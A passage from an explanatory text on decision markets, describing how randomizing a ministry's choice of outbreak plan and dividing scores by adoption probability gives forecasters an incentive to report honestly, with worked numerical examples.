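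The split does not by itself combine the predictors' evidence. If the forecaster first gives the adviser conditional forecasts, the forecaster can influence the plan and again has a reason to mislead. The ministry could instead give every predictor a fixed share in the outcome and no reward for accuracy. They would all gain from a better decision, so none would lose by sharing its documents.

### Choosing partly at random

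Chen and colleagues keep the reward for accuracy but remove its dependence on the choice. In their method, the ministry gives every plan some chance of adoption, draws one at random according to those chances, and divides the score by the drawn plan's chance of adoption.

Suppose the ministry adopts the better-looking plan with a probability of 95% and the other with a probability of 5%. If it adopts the unlikely plan, it multiplies the score for that plan by 20. Because this happens only one time in twenty, both plans count equally in a predictor's expected score, whichever looks better. With a subsidised starting forecast of 50% for each plan, A's honest forecasts earn an expected 0 points on plan 1 and 0.193 on plan 2. If A understates its forecast for plan 1 as 10%, it loses an expected 0.511 points on that plan, and its expected total falls from 0.193 to −0.318.

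This method works even if the predictors have different beliefs. It also fixes the problem with forecasts that assume the action will be taken, because dividing by the probability cancels the effect of the rivals' reports on the choice. In the vaccine example, A would do best to report its own 80%. But if a predictor can forecast more than once, it may still gain by misleading others early on.

Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can give these incentives unless every action has a positive probability. In the example, this means adopting the worse plan 5% of the time, which lowers the average chance of ending the outbreak by 1.5 percentage points. Reducing the randomness raises the largest possible payment. With a starting forecast of 50%, the ministry could owe up to 13.9 points if the unlikely plan has a 5% chance of being adopted, and up to 69.3 points if it has a 1% chance.

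The predictors also have to believe the ministry will follow through. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would really hire the slower developer because of a random draw. A ministry would have even more reason to back out if the draw selected a plan forecast to be catastrophic. It can remove plans it already knows are unacceptable, but it may need the forecasts to identify others. Hudson proves that two or more predictors will forecast honestly even if the ministry randomises only among plans it would accept if it knew the truth, but this proof again requires the predictors to have the same beliefs.
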